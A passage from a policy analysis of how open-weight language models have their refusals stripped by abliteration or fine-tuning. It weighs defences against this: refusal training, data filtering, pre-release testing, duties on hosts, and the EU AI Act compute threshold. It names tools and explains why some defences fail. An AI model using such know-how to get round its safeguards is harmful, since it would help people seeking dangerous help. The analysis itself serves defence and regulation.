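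Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because none of their SmolLM2 versions used refusal examples alone. The edit they tested was also weak, since it removed none of Qwen3's refusals, while producers regularly make working abliterated versions of Qwen models. Heretic might produce an edit that defeats the full recipe too.

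If the approach withstands stronger edits, it would make altering a model harder for both beginners and experts. But developers have to adopt it before training begins, so it cannot help models that are already public. The study measured only refusals, so it does not show how the extra safety training affects a model's other abilities.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering training data can also keep a model from learning dangerous facts. In the measure described earlier, which multiplies compliance by accuracy, refusal training lowers compliance and abliteration raises it again. Filtering lowers accuracy, which abliteration can't restore. Putting the knowledge back would require suitable documents, enough subject knowledge to choose them well, and another training run, and a hobbyist who can run Heretic may have none of these.

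Filtering dangerous material out of training data has the strongest case of any measure available to developers, because software has automated the removal of a model's refusals but mostly not the retraining needed to restore filtered knowledge. The evidence that filtering works is still mixed. WXXI News reports early research in which filtering out material on biological weapons reduced how often a model gave potentially harmful information. Casper and colleagues judged the filtering of gpt-oss ineffective, and Moonshot's filtering had only a modest effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

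Filtering should work best for rare, specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. It works poorly against fraud or malware, which draw on ordinary persuasion and programming. A user can also paste a missing document into the conversation, and a capable model may be able to use it. Filtering also makes the model less useful to biologists and defenders whose questions depend on the deleted material. They could still use a hosted model that retains it, but would lose the privacy of working on their own machines.

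Developers could also test what an altered version of a model would do before they publish its weights. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants them to try to remove their own safeguards, publish the results, and restrict or cancel the release if a highly capable model's safeguards prove easy to remove. He wrote in 2026 that he knew of no major open-weight release with such a test. OpenAI's gpt-oss study, described earlier, comes close. Such a test affects the skill needed to remove safeguards only if the developer acts on the result.

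### Duties for hosts and companies that run models

In late April 2026, the counterterrorism research consortium NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Afterwards, the Tennessee Republican Andy Ogles said he was frightened by "how readily available some of this content or software is" on what he called a kind of black market, according to WXXI News. Most of this material is on a public website run by a well-known company, which makes it easier to regulate than a black market. Legislators also learn little from watching experts operate a model about whether a beginner could set one up or whether the answers would work.

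An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed US agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release and a classified process for measuring the models' cyber capabilities. Both cover what a developer's new model can do, so they don't address people who remove its safeguards after release.

Australia already places duties on hosts. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) says a "Model Distribution Platform" may have to enforce policies against the most serious illegal material, give users a way to report it, and take steps to disrupt and deter its sharing. These duties target child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, not models that fail to refuse requests. Most legitimate users of uncensored models are therefore unaffected, but fraud and hacking aren't covered.

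Hadley wants to extend duties to inference providers, the companies that run models for customers, and thinks they should make proportionate checks on anyone running a stripped model at scale. The checks would have the most effect on very large models, which few people can run at home, and on customers who lack the skill to set up a smaller one. Abliteration, which sells access to an altered GLM-5.3, would be an obvious company to cover. Identity checks could discourage its criminal customers, but security testers would also have to reveal who they are and perhaps which client they work for.

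A company that only rents out computers has a harder task because it may not know which model a customer has loaded, and would have to inspect private files or send test prompts to find out. Lin and colleagues propose that cloud and training services vet the data customers use for fine-tuning. Vetting could catch a dataset of harmful answers but would miss abliteration, which involves no training data. Neither duty would apply to a small model run on a laptop, and Hadley himself expects stripped models to appear on services in permissive countries.

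### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that trained it. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If so, the modifier's duties cover only the modification.

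Abliteration comes nowhere near this threshold. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, and running a model takes about two. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta reported for Llama 3:

original training = 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 calculations

threshold = one third of this ≈ 2.4 × 10^23

An abliteration program has to run the model many times to find a good edit. Even if it processed 10 million tokens, which is a generous assumption, the total would be:

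abliteration = 2 × 8 billion × 10 million = 1.6 × 10^17

The threshold is about 1.5 million times the computing used in the abliteration run, and it is doubtful whether running a model in this way counts as training it. When a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed figure instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that figure is a third of 10^23 floating-point operations, still about 200,000 times what the abliteration run used.

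Fine-tuning rarely qualifies either. To reach the threshold for this model, a producer would have to train it on 5 trillion tokens. A set of 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each contains a millionth of that. The guidelines therefore leave almost everyone who removes safeguards outside the provider rules, though other laws may apply to what they do with the result.

The Commission could lower the threshold without amending the Act, since the figure appears only in its guidance. But no compute threshold can separate abliteration from harmless changes, because a hospital that trains a model on its medical notes uses more computing power than someone who abliterates it. Lawmakers could instead regulate anyone whose changes make a model refuse less. That rule would cover abliteration, but it could also cover the hospital, since Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also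 made models' answers to harmful requests less safe. A rule based on intent would exempt the hospital, but regulators would have to prove what a producer meant to do, and many producers are known only by a username.
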